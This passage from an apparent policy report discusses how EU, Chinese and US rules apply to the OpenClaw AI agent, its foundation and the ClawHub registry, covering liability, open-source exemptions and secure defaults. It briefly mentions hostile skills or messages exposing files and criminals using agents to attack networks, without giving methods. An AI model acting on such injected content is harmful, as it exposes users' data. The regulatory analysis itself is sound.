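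The attack on LiteLLM's release process put malicious code into the product and onto users' machines, so a similar attack could count as a severe incident. A malicious plugin is harder to classify. OpenClaw treats many harmful actions by installed plugins as expected behaviour, but the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A regulator could therefore decide that something is reportable even if OpenClaw's security policy excludes it.

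### Whether the OpenClaw Foundation is a steward

The OpenClaw Foundation probably meets the definition of a steward. It is a legal entity with full-time staff, it gives the project continuing support, and companies build commercial products on the software. Donations from companies do not by themselves make its work commercial. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, also allow a non-profit to earn money if it spends all its profit on its non-profit aims.

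The foundation could become a manufacturer if it began selling an edition of OpenClaw for profit. A business that sells such an edition under its own name would have a manufacturer's duties, even if the foundation's staff wrote almost all the code. It would have to check the components it uses, report any flaws to their maintainers, and share any fixes it develops. A product offered only as an online service may fall under other EU rules instead.

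OpenClaw is still on the European market even though its foundation is based in America, but orders against the foundation are harder to enforce. If a European authority found that a steward had neglected its duties, it could require corrective action but could not fine the steward. A company selling a product built on OpenClaw therefore has more reason to worry about breaching its duties than the foundation does.

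ClawHub is a separate case because it distributes other people's software. According to the recitals, merely hosting open-source software in a public repository does not count as placing it on the market. A registry that supplied paid extensions as part of a business could be doing so.

### Product liability and the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for how companies must prevent and report security problems, while the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The directive treats software as a product and doesn't require the victim to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

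The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would normally cover a volunteer who publishes a faulty agent for free. If a company builds that agent into a product and sells it, a victim can claim against the company, even though the defect was in the volunteer's code.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a defect caused an agent to permanently wipe someone's family photographs, the owner could therefore have a claim. If an agent only copied private documents, the owner would have a much weaker claim, because a breach of privacy alone isn't on the list. A company can't reduce its liability simply because a hacker exploited the defect, which matters for agents that read text from strangers.

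The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption also does not cover prohibited uses or certain transparency duties. An employer that adapted OpenClaw to rank job applicants, for example, could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider despite OpenClaw's open-source licence.

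In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, while keeping the open-source exclusion. Neither the existing rules nor the proposed ones would do much about a criminal's private agent, since someone willing to break into a government network is unlikely to complete the paperwork required of AI providers.

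### Chinese restrictions and American standards

Chinese authorities have focused on where people install OpenClaw. In February 2026, the industry ministry warned that installations with default or poor settings could be at high risk, and advised organisations to check their internet exposure, login controls and permissions. In March, China's national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw's default security was extremely weak. The authorities also moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies and state-run companies.

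An employer can restrict the use of OpenClaw on office computers through software controls and discipline, without waiting for the framework to change. These restrictions reduce the chance that a hostile skill or message will expose official files, but they do not stop an attacker from running OpenClaw on a private server and using it to target those files.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on standards for agents in general. In January 2026, it asked for evidence on how to secure them. In February, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on security and identity. A NIST centre also proposed a project on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do.

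Standards could help a company tell its own agent from an impostor and limit each agent's access. But they are voluntary, so they would affect a hostile operator only if the services the operator wanted to reach refused agents without an acceptable identity. Such refusals would also shut out honest people whose agents did not support the standard.

### The dispute over legal duties

Technology executives at a February 2026 meeting said there was little clear legal precedent on who is responsible for an agent's conduct. *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) reports that they wanted consequences for bad behaviour, because spam and fraud often cost the perpetrator nothing. They suggested removing bad actors from platforms and making larger companies accountable, for example by having them underwrite agents.

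The participants assumed that most users would not host their own agents. OpenClaw users commonly do, so no hosting company has full control over the agent. Holding large companies accountable would therefore work better for managed products than for a copy on someone's laptop.

The best argument for duties on manufacturers is that a target's security can decide whether an attack succeeds. Unit 42's agent failed to exploit its chosen targets because the necessary features were off or required a login. In Taiwan, according to Dream, attackers got in through basic weaknesses. A law that requires secure default settings and prompt fixes could protect future targets even if it never reached an attacker. It would also put some of the cost on companies that earn money from the software.

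Those benefits are possible without regulating volunteers, who could lose scarce time to compliance. Someone must work out which security reports describe a real flaw and whether anyone is exploiting it. The OpenClaw Foundation has staff for this, whereas xz had a single volunteer. The EU partly addresses this concern by exempting contributors and ruling out fines for stewards, but it cannot prevent companies from sending volunteers long security questionnaires to help with their own compliance.

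Legal uncertainty may also lead organisations to reject useful agents. Carter and Hermansen describe companies adopting a defensive posture because they don't know who will be responsible when something goes wrong. Clear duties could make those companies more willing to use agents, but broad duties on everyone who shares code could discourage people from publishing it.

Most of the visible enforcement so far has been account bans and removals. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, which were only some of those Anthropic closed for cyber misuse. Closing an account does not show that its owner stopped attacking people. Companies cannot be fined for breaching the Cyber Resilience Act's main product duties before December 2027, and the new liability rules have yet to take effect, so no record exists yet of whether either makes companies sell safer agents.
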